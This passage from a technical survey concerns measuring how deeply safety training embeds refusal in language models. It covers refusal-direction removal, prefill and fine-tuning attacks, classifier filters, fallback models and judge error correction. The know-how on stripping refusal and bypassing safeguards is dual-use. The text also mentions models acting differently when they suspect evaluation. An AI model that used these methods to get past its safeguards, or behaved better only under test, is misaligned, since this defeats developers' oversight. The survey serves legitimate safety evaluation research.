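They calculated one candidate for each layer and each marker token after the request. They then tested the candidates on separate validation requests and chose the one that best met three criteria: removing it suppressed refusal, adding it caused refusal, and the model's other behaviour changed as little as possible.

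Removing a direction means subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and x is a list of activations, the new activations are

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (6, 3) on harmful requests and (2, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A new harmful request with activations (7, 1) has a component of 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 6.2 along r̂. Subtracting 6.2r̂ from the activations leaves (2.04, −2.72), which has no component along r̂ and is unchanged at right angles to it.

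Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token in 13 aligned models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the removal and refused far fewer after it. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed after removal, so general damage to the models probably doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

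The size of this effect could serve as a score:

effect = ASR after removal − ASR before removal.

If a model's refusals depend heavily on one direction, removing that direction would have a large effect. A small effect could mean that the model has other ways to refuse, or that the tester picked a poor direction. Arditi and colleagues call their method an existence proof and say it is probably not the best way to extract the direction.

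The effect also depends on the surrounding prompt. The table gives attack success rates (%) on 159 HarmBench requests. The first two columns of figures are for models with their default system prompts.

| Model | Before removal | After removal | After removal, no system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
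| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With its system prompt, Llama-2 70B seems almost immune to removing the direction. Without the prompt, removing it produces harmful answers to most requests, and Llama-2 7B resists slightly less than any of the Qwen models. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that these do not fully explain the difference between the two families. The figures without a system prompt are the better measure of what safety training has embedded in the weights, especially since anyone who can remove the direction can also drop the prompt.

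### Scoring the effect

A binary judge can exaggerate or hide the effect of removing part of a model's refusal direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates explicit refusals by Gemma-2-9B-IT from deflections, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the request. In one test, the model explicitly refused every harmful request. After the researchers removed one component of the refusal direction at layer 31, it explicitly refused 75%, deflected 15% and did neither on 10%. The refusal rate therefore falls by 25 percentage points if only explicit refusals count, and by 10 points if deflections count too.

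*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures refusal at the first output token instead of judging whole answers. It compares the model's scores for tokens that usually begin a refusal with those for tokens that usually begin a compliant answer, then measures how far removing the refusal direction shifts the balance. This gives a continuous score, which the paper reports with confidence intervals. As a control, the researchers also removed random directions from Qwen2.5-Omni. This shifted the balance by at most 0.02 at every place they tested, which shows that removing just any direction is not enough. But shallow alignment already has its greatest effect at the first token, so the score is of little use for measuring how far into an answer the protection extends.

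Another option is to remove the direction gradually. With a dose α between 0 and 1, for example, the formula would become

x′ = x − α (r̂ · x) r̂,

and the score would be the smallest dose at which refusal fails. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses graded doses to compare refusals in conversation with refusals to carry out a request through a software tool. In every model where both kinds failed, the tool refusals failed at a lower dose. Conversational refusals often survived the whole usable range, which gives only a lower bound on their breaking dose. A graded score still separates models or behaviours that would look identical after complete removal.

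### One direction or several?

The refusal direction that researchers find depends on which requests they compare and which token's activations they use. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared requests that the model refused with requests that it did not. The 2026 paper also used activations from the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B but from the fifth token from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. Two studies can therefore both report an effect of removing the refusal direction when they have removed different directions.

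A model may also have several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts covering different types of refusal and found that they produced geometrically distinct directions. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets still suppressed refusal broadly, so the types seem to share a large common component. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly similar across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions varied more. The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama-2, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A tester who uses a narrow set of prompts might remove only one type of refusal and mistake the remaining refusals for evidence that the safety training is deeply embedded.

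Safety training can move the direction too. Xie and colleagues trained models to resist attacks, then removed either the direction recalculated for the trained model or the one from the original aligned model. Their own method, DeepRefusal, randomly suppresses the original direction during training. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Trained model | Recalculated direction removed | Original direction removed |
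| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breaking | 1.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama-2-7B with circuit breaking | 66.0 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B with DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B with DeepRefusal | 36.9 | 0.0 |

Neither direction is always the more damaging one to remove. Circuit breaking would seem to make Llama-3 highly resistant if testers removed only the recalculated direction, and Llama-2 highly resistant if they removed only the original one. The 0.0% in the last row comes from removing the direction that the model had learned to do without, and a recalculated direction shows that the protection is partial. Testers should try at least both directions and report the worse result, which is still only a lower limit because removing another direction could do more damage.

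### Predicting when refusal will fail

As with the divergence curve, the real test of an internal indicator is whether it predicts robustness in models it was not fitted to. Robustness here means how long a prefill, how many samples or how much fine-tuning it takes before a model stops refusing. None of these studies reports such a prediction.

Measurements of internal activity do support narrower predictions. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely Llama-2's activations on new requests matched the refusal direction. The similarity averaged 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted. This similarity predicts whether the model will refuse a request under ordinary conditions, which a tester could also find out by sending the request.

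Probes are especially hard to transfer to a new model. *Any-Depth Alignment* fits a separate probe for each model, at a layer and marker token chosen for that model. The probe's weights would be meaningless in another network, where the same position in the list of activations can represent something unrelated. A summary such as the breaking dose is easier to transfer, if testers calculate the direction the same way each time. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tool refusals were fragile both at low doses and under optimised attack prompts, so the internal score agreed with the result of an ordinary attack. But this compares two behaviours within the same models, so it does not show that a model with a higher breaking dose would withstand more prefilling or fine-tuning than another model.

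## What can be measured when the weights are closed?

Outsiders can't probe a closed model's activations or remove its refusal direction, because the developer doesn't release the weights. Customers send text to an interface that runs the model and returns its answer. What a tester can learn about alignment depth depends on what else the interface lets customers control.

| Access | What a tester can measure with it | Substitute without it |
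| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in and out | Harmfulness rate, repeated attempts, reworded requests | None |
| Control of sampling | Refusal at other temperatures, top-k and top-p values | More samples at the default settings |
| Token probabilities | Chance of a refusing first token, from one query | Counting openings over many samples |
| Prefill | Refusal recovery, resampled openings | Sorting complete answers by how they begin |
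| Fine-tuning service | Fine-tuning budget, within the provider's rules | Tests on open models |
| Full weights | Probes, removal of the refusal direction, unrestricted fine-tuning, and divergence if the base model is also available | Tests on open models |

### Making do with text

A tester who sees only a model's text can estimate how often its answers open without a refusal by sending the same request many times and counting. If 10 of 1,000 answers open without one, the estimate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. An interface that returned token probabilities would give much of this information in a single query.

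The divergence curve is harder to replace, because providers rarely offer the base model's token probabilities. Fu and colleagues avoided the need for a base model by running one model with and without a safety instruction. A tester who can't see token probabilities could run a crude version of their comparison by sorting sampled openings into refusals and everything else. If 90% of openings are refusals without the instruction and 99% are refusals with it, the divergence between the two splits is

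0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.10) ≈ 0.07 nats.

Grouping openings can lower KL divergence but not raise it, so apart from sampling error this estimate is a lower bound on the true value. It measures the effect of an instruction rather than of training, and it covers only the opening. To measure the divergence at token 20 of a fixed harmful answer, the tester would have to supply the first 19 tokens, which requires prefill.

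The resampled-prefix test also needs prefill to make the model continue its own short openings. Without prefill, the tester can collect complete answers and sort them by how they begin. This gives the chance of a non-refusing opening and the chance of harm after one, but it takes many more queries. If one answer in 200 opens without a refusal, collecting 100 such answers takes about 20,000 queries.

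Providers can also make it expensive to send many harmful queries. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not charge for requests that its safety filters blocked before any output (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). By September it was charging for such requests in three categories, including biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to circumvent the safeguards.

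### Prefill and sampling controls

Anthropic's interface once let outsiders write the start of a model's reply, called a prefill, and so test whether the model recovered from a harmful opening. Anthropic recommended prefill to customers for skipping preambles or enforcing a format, but it did not work with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. The prefill result for Claude Sonnet 4 in *Any-Depth Alignment* depended on this kind of access.

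Newer Claude models reject prefill. Anthropic's technical reference, *Create a Message*, still describes the feature but warns that models without support return an error. A release note from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), says the change began with Claude 4.6. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the same error for both models. That leaves Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the only models in the current reference that accept prefill, and Anthropic plans to retire the first two by late January 2027.

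There is one exception: when a safety filter interrupts an answer, the customer can pass the partial text to another Claude model to continue. The text must match what the first model wrote, so a tester can't choose the harmful opening or its length.

Rejecting prefill makes the product safer by blocking a route of attack, but it doesn't change the weights, so alignment depth stays the same. Developers can still run the prefill test privately, as Anthropic did when it compared Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. But if both models reject prefill from customers, nobody outside the company can check the comparison or plot the full recovery curve.

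Anthropic has also restricted sampling. According to its *Release Notes* for August 2025, Opus 4.1 accepts a temperature or a top-p value, but not both. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 keep the sampling restrictions of Opus 5. The current command-line version of the reference lists none of these settings and no option for token probabilities. On models that accept only the default settings, the decoding test is limited to repeated sampling at those settings.

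Fable 5.1 reasons before it answers, and customers can't turn this off. They can read a summary of the reasoning, but asking the model to reproduce the reasoning in its answer may lead to a refusal. Prefill is also blocked, so testers can't start the reasoning with harmful text or leave it empty. Those two conditions produced very different results for GPT-OSS.

### Fine-tuning through the developer's service

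A fine-tuning service lets customers retrain a closed model without seeing its weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer can then use the result. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies fine-tuning attacks as needing access to the parameters, but some of them need only a service like this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies of tampering used such services.

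In the best-known test, from 2023, Xiangyu Qi and his colleagues undermined the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on as few as ten harmful examples. The Llama-2 attack used ten times as many unique examples, though the number of passes over the data may have differed.

A budget measured through a fine-tuning service depends on the provider's safeguards as well as the model. The provider may screen the training data, limit the settings or test the finished model before releasing it. If the provider rejects the data, the tester learns nothing about how firmly refusal is embedded in the weights. If the provider silently drops some harmful examples, the measured budget is too large. Researchers have studied whether harmful training data can get past this kind of screening.

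OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI has also set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions, which will also make the 2023 experiment impossible to repeat.

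### Which part of the product refused?

Casper and colleagues describe how developers of closed models combine safety training with content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies. The classifiers screen requests before the model answers or screen the answer as the model writes it. When a harmful request fails, the cause could be the model's training, a classifier or a restriction on the account.

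Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a share m of requests, and the filters stop a share c of those answers. The product's attack success rate is

ASR = m × (1 − c).

A model that gives harmful answers 40% of the time, behind filters that stop 95% of them, has the same attack success rate (2%) as an unfiltered model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time. But an attacker who gets past the first model's filters will succeed 40% of the time.

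When the weights are closed, it is easy to credit safety training with robustness that comes from another part of the system, such as a filter. Wu and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo more robust to jailbreaks than DeepSeek's models and suggest that the likely reason is stronger safety optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They may be right, but a filter in front of GPT-4 Turbo could produce the same result.

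Some interfaces can show whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate safety classifier. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and several other Claude models run with such classifiers, and when one blocks a request, the response normally names a category such as cybersecurity or biology. Bricken and colleagues explain that refusals by the model itself carry the same general "refusal" code, so only the category identifies a classifier. If the category is empty, the tester can't be sure whether the model or a classifier refused.

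When a filter blocks a request before any output, a tester can't see what the model would have done, even if every response is labeled correctly. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests. The filter blocks 70, the model refuses 25, and the remaining 5 get harmful answers. Without the filter, the model could have given harmful answers to anywhere from 5% to 75% of the requests, depending on how it would have handled the 70 that were blocked. The rate among the 30 requests that reached the model is about 17%, but those are not a random sample. The filter probably caught the most blatant requests, and the model might have refused those too.

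A block that arrives partway through an answer is more informative because it shows that the model had started writing. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that these labelled interruptions began with the Claude 4 models, so some of the apparent refusals in the prefill result for Claude Sonnet 4 could have come from a filter rather than the model.

### When another model answers

A system may send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Opus 4.8 answers queries that Fable 5's filters flag. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A test that sends requests to Fable 5 may therefore partly measure Opus 4.8's behavior.

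If the filters divert a share b of harmful requests, the main model gives harmful answers to a share m′ of the rest, and the fallback model gives them to a share f of the diverted ones, then

ASR = (1 − b) × m′ + b × f.

With b at 90%, m′ at 30% and f at 2%, the total is 3% + 1.8% = 4.8%. More than a third of the successful attacks would come from the fallback model, although it is far safer than the main one. The blogger paddo (2026) claims in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If that is accurate, those successes do not measure how firmly Fable itself refuses.

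On the developer interface, fallback is optional, and the response names the model that produced it. A tester who wants to measure one model should turn fallback off, because otherwise later turns in a conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without the usual marker of a switch.

### Testing with the filters switched off

The cleanest way to separate model from product is to run the same requests with and without the filters. The share of harmful answers that the filters stop is then

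c = 1 − ASR with filters / ASR without filters.

Outsiders need the developer's agreement to test the underlying model. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), METR (a non-profit evaluator) and Frontier Design did so before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some filters may still be on during such tests, so an evaluator's report should state which safeguards were running.

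Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Someone with access to both could send each the same requests and attribute much of the difference in responses to the filters. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in those areas, so filtering may still affect Mythos results, though less than it affects Fable results.

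Filters can affect results even on harmless work. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, and attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If two configurations of the same weights can score that differently on a test of ability, their refusal scores could differ by at least as much.

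Removing the filters can also change which attacks work best, because a prompt then only has to get the model to answer. If a tester searches for attacks separately with and without the filters, the formula for c compares two different sets of prompts. To isolate the filters' effect, the tester should use the same set in both conditions and report the best attack for each condition separately.

The model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, and turning off the filters does not prevent this. A model that refuses more firmly under test would look more deeply aligned than it is. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security.

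### What developers publish

Developers' published results are a mixture of tests on models and tests on products. The table sorts several of Anthropic's.

| Published result | What was running | What it mainly measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 had mixed harmlessness results compared with Mythos 5 | The model with lighter safeguards | The model's ordinary refusals |
| Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's own prefill test | The model's recovery |
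| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 | The model with full safeguards | The product |
| Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 | Filters in early testing | The filters |
| Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities | The model with safeguards disabled | Ability |

Only the prefill comparison bears directly on depth. The harmlessness tests are the closest to an ordinary harmfulness rate. Anthropic reports that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, while the safeguards stayed as robust. A tester who counted every refusal by the product might conclude from this drop that the new model was less firmly trained, when the developer had mainly made the filters more precise.

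How much we learn from the absence of a critical jailbreak depends on how hard people looked for one. Expert testers can record how many hours they need to find a general jailbreak, a method that works on many harmful requests. If they find none, the hours they spent are only a lower limit on the time needed, just as a fine-tuning run that ends before refusals fail gives only a lower limit on the fine-tuning needed.

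These figures are imprecise. Suppose a team has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour. If it finds one after 10 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time to find one runs from about 3 to 400 hours. If it finds nothing in 30 hours, the 95% lower confidence bound on that average is about 10 hours. Experts also learn as they work and reuse methods from earlier models, so the same number of hours can represent very different amounts of effort.

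The number of hours an expert needs to get harmful output measures the model itself only if the filters are off. With filters on, the expert may spend most of that time getting past a classifier, which the developer can make harder to bypass without retraining the model. Monitoring similarly affects success over repeated attempts, because a developer that notices thousands of harmful requests can suspend the account. To measure the model, the evaluator needs an agreed number of fresh samples, with monitoring and filters turned off.

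### Open models as a substitute

Testers can run an open model's weights directly, so they can use every measure covered so far, and a refusal can't come from a hidden filter. The model also stays available unchanged, whereas a provider can update or withdraw a closed one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the most capable open models lag behind closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, so differences in size and ability are becoming weaker reasons to dismiss comparisons between the two.

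But results vary too much between open models for any one of them to represent a particular closed model. The FAR.AI prefill study, for example, found wide differences between the open models it tested. A developer's open model isn't an obvious substitute for its closed ones either. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-OSS with o3, but they measured dangerous ability, not how firmly either model refuses.

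Researchers can use open models to find out which tests are informative without access to the weights. They could measure refusal recovery and fine-tuning budgets with full access on a range of open models, then test the same models using only text and default sampling to see how well the results predict the full measurements. Repeating the restricted tests with a filter added to each model would show how well they still predict those measurements in a product. If a text-only score fails to predict recovery on open models, there is little reason to trust it on a closed model, where nobody outside the company can check it.

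## Can scores be compared across models?

Tests on a range of open models are informative only if a score means the same thing for each model, and often it does not. Two models that behave identically can get different scores because they divide text into different tokens or because a judge misreads one model's answers more often than the other's.

### Tokens of different lengths

Every model family has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, Llama 3's has about 128,000 and Gemma's has about 256,000. A larger vocabulary usually contains more whole words, so the same sentence takes fewer tokens. Meta said that Llama 3's tokenizer needed up to 15% fewer tokens than Llama 2's.

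Take a sentence of 56 characters, "The committee postponed the announcement until Thursday." Two invented tokenizers might split it like this:

| Tokenizer | Split | Tokens | Characters per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The / committee / postponed / the / announcement / until / Thursday / . | 8 | 7 |
| B | The / comm / ittee / post / pon / ed / the / announ / cement / until / Th / urs / day / . | 14 | 4 |

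If these rates held for a whole answer, a 20-token prefill would contain 140 characters with tokenizer A and 80 with tokenizer B. Suppose two models, one using each tokenizer, both recover half the time after 112 characters of harmful text. The half-recovery length is then 16 tokens for the model with tokenizer A and 28 for the model with tokenizer B, so the second model looks far more deeply aligned. Real tokenizers usually differ less than this on English. Using Meta's 15% figure, 20 Llama 3 tokens correspond to at most about 24 Llama 2 tokens.

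Counting characters removes most of the problem within one language, but not between languages, because a single Chinese character can carry as much meaning as an English word. Counting words doesn't work for code or for languages written without spaces. Measuring position as a share of the answer puts long and short answers on one scale, but the first 10% of a 2,000-character answer reveals much more than the first 10% of a 200-character one.

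Characters are the best default unit of length. The tester can cut each harmful answer at fixed character lengths, move each cut to the nearest end of a word, and give every model the same text. A cut inside a word could leave a model with a fragment it has rarely seen, which might change how it continues for reasons unrelated to safety.

Token counts are still worth reporting, because each token is another chance for the model to switch to a refusal. If two models have a 2% chance of switching at every token, the one with tokenizer B will switch within the example sentence about 25% of the time, and the one with tokenizer A about 15% of the time.

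For some models, depth in tokens has no direct equivalent. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several positions at each step, in no fixed order. In *DIFFUGUARD*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) forced a refusal word into the first position at different steps and found that inserting it at an earlier step reduced attack success more.

### Divergence over different vocabularies

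KL divergence compares probabilities token by token, so it isn't defined for two models with different vocabularies. An aligned model and its base model normally share a vocabulary, so the original divergence curves can be computed. It is harder to compare the curve for one pair, such as the Llama-2 models, with the curve for another, such as the Gemma models.

Suppose that after the word "I", a base model gives "can" a probability of 0.9 and "cannot" a probability of 0.1, while the aligned model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. If each word is one token, the divergence at that position is 1.99 nats. If the tokenizer instead splits "cannot" into "can" and "not", both models give the token "can" a probability of 1, so the divergence there is zero. The 1.99 nats appear one position later, where the models give "not" different probabilities, so the peak moves even though neither model behaves differently.

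Summing the divergence over a fixed stretch of text and reporting it in nats per 100 characters reduces this effect. The total is independent of the tokenizer only on average, and only over text that the aligned model writes itself. For harmful answers from another source, the total is an approximation.

A cleaner solution is to estimate the probability that each model begins a refusal within the next, say, 100 characters, and to calculate the divergence between the resulting distributions over refusing and not refusing. This measure doesn't depend on the models' vocabularies. It requires many sampled continuations at each position and ignores changes that don't affect refusal, but refusal is the behaviour of interest.

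Neither method gives the two pairs a common starting point, because a base model pretrained on many chatbot conversations may already refuse some requests. Testers should therefore report the base model's refusal rate alongside the curve.

### Chat templates and system prompts

A chat template is the fixed format that software applies to a conversation before the model reads it. It marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and usually has a place for a system prompt. Each model family is trained with its own template, so models from different families receive the same request as different text.

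Refusal seems to depend partly on these markers. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, repeating the assistant's marker partway through an answer stopped most jailbreak attempts on Llama-3.1 but fewer than half on Ministral. A test that leaves out the markers or uses the wrong ones could therefore weaken one model's refusals much more than another's.

The layout can also hide a model's knowledge, as it did for TAR's first released version. Comparing an aligned model in its own template with a base model that has none carries a similar risk, because the base model may not follow the request at all.

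System prompts can change a ranking completely. Li and colleagues tested four diffusion models against PAD, an attack designed for such models, with and without a short safety reminder in the system prompt. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | No reminder | With reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 93.65 | 30.58 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.69 | 15.00 |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 99.23 | 78.08 |
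| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 99.23 | 98.65 |

All four models look almost equally weak without the reminder, but their rates range from 15% to nearly 99% with it. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, Llama-2 looked much more resistant than Qwen with the default system prompts and about equally resistant without them.

To measure what training has put into the weights, testers should run each model with its own chat template and no system prompt. A second run with the same system prompt for every model would show how well each follows safety instructions. Some templates insert a default system prompt when none is given, so testers should save the exact text each model received.

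### Models that reason separately

A reasoning model's ranking can reverse depending on where the prefill is placed. In the comparison by Struppek and colleagues, GPT-OSS was among the weakest models when its reasoning was left empty and a generic prefill began its final answer. It was the strongest when the prefill began its reasoning, the position mainly used for the other reasoning models.

The judge may also read the reasoning, the final answer or both, and each choice favours a different kind of model. The fairest solution is to run both prefill positions wherever the model allows it and to score the reasoning and the final answer separately.

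Length limits also affect whether scores can be compared. Struppek and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens for answers to harmful requests but 16,384 for mathematics and science questions, to leave room for long reasoning. A model that reaches the lower limit while still reasoning has neither refused nor answered. Testers should report how often this happens instead of counting such cases as safe.

### How much harmfulness measures disagree

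Even with identical prompts and settings, the score depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Hossain and colleagues checked whether scores on StrongREJECT, the measure they used for their main results, rose together with scores on three other measures after fine-tuning attacks. The correlations were 0.71 with JailbreakBench, 0.54 with Policy-Eval and 0.66 with SafetyGap. Squaring these correlations gives the variation StrongREJECT shares with each measure, which is about 50%, 29% and 44%. This much agreement is enough to tell a badly damaged model from an intact one, but is weak support for ranking models with similar scores.

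Two versions of StrongREJECT can also disagree. One uses GPT-4o-mini to score each answer against a written rubric, and the other uses a small Gemma model trained to reproduce the rubric's scores. The table shows average harmfulness under malicious attacks on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | GPT-4o-mini with rubric | Trained Gemma model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |
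| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Qwen3-4B scores as less harmful than its base model on both versions of StrongREJECT. But the CRL defence doesn't change the first score and lowers the second by 0.06, so whether it shows any effect against malicious attacks depends on the version. If a paper reports "StrongREJECT" without naming the version, its scores are uncertain by about 0.1.

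Li and colleagues found larger disagreements when they compared two automated judges with people. The table gives attack success rates (%), including those for WildJailbreak, a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts.

| Model and attack | Llama Guard 3 | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, WildJailbreak | 7.75 | 22.50 | 23.95 |
| Dream, WildJailbreak | 0.40 | 2.00 | 3.30 |
| LLaDA, PAD | 86.54 | 91.50 | 93.65 |
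| Dream, PAD | 70.38 | 90.00 | 99.23 |

In the first row, Llama Guard's figure is about a third of the human one. Under PAD, LLaDA is 16 points more vulnerable than Dream by Llama Guard's scores, Dream is nearly 6 points more vulnerable than LLaDA by GPT-4o-mini's, and the two are almost equal by human scores. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. The human readers judged only whether the model tried to refuse, so they counted a compliant but useless answer as a success. They read only 200 answers per dataset, but that gives the 22.5% a standard error of about 3 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

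### Judges and attacked models

A judge's accuracy in one study does not reliably predict its accuracy in another. Llama Guard 3 undercounted harm in one study, where it missed many successful attacks on LLaDA. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), it agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, but it overcounted harm because all five of its errors were false alarms. ShieldGemma-9B, the strictest of the other judges in that paper, missed ten answers that the raters considered compliant.

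A judge's accuracy also varies with the model under test. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, Llama Guard agreed with people on 77.2% to 92.6% of answers, depending on which of five models wrote them. Two newer judges, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, differed by roughly 30% in the attack success rates they gave DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. The FAR.AI prefill study uses the same two judges and requires both to agree, so each score depends on whichever judge is stricter on that model's answers.

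*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges averaged below 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy varied with the combination of model and attack. When the only attack was repeated sampling, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on Gemma 3 27B.

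These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which excludes plain refusals, the easiest answers to judge. Suppose a judge correctly labels all 900 obvious refusals in a set of 1,000 answers, but only 57 of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%, close to the agreement in the more favourable study. The two findings are therefore compatible, but the judge's errors are all among the answers that determine the attack success rate.

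Only about 22% of StrongREJECT's alarms were correct: people rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless (the paper's text swaps the two percentages). The figure is this low partly because some attacks try up to 10,000 variations per request and so collect rare false alarms. In one comparison, this kind of attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

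Adding judges has limited benefit. On some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, three of the four were each right only 17% to 30% of the time. Judges trained on similar examples probably make similar mistakes, so agreement between them cannot replace human labels. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both the model and its prompt, so papers should publish both.

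### Correcting for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes as harmless. In these terms, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues becomes

reported rate = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate. Suppose that two models each give harmful answers to 10% of requests. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports

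0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5%

for the first. On the second model's answers, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, so it reports

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 7.9%.

The first model appears to be 1.7 times as harmful as the second. Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first model this is 0.085 / 0.85, and for the second 0.069 / 0.69. Both equal 10%.

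The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses, and at low rates the specificity estimate matters most. If a tester measures the first judge's specificity on 100 harmless answers and finds five false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. With 2,000 harmless answers and 100 false alarms, that range narrows to about 9% to 11%. If the reported rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative result, which is a sign that the estimated specificity is wrong for this model.

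*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction: it multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. In the example, precision is 67% for the first model and 89% for the second, and the corrected rates are 9% and 7%. Both are too low because this method removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. Precision also changes with the true rate, so precision measured on one model can't be reused for another. If the first model gave harmful answers half the time, the same judge's precision would be 95%.

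A tester can fill the gap by having people read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. For the first model, the judge flags 13.5% of answers and people confirm 67% of those. Among the other 86.5%, they would find about 1.2% harmful. The total is

0.135 × 0.667 + 0.865 × 0.012 ≈ 10%.

This requires fresh labels for every model and every attack, but no error rates from other studies. The correction should come before any step that takes the best of several attempts, because that step multiplies false alarms.

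### Ability and starting point

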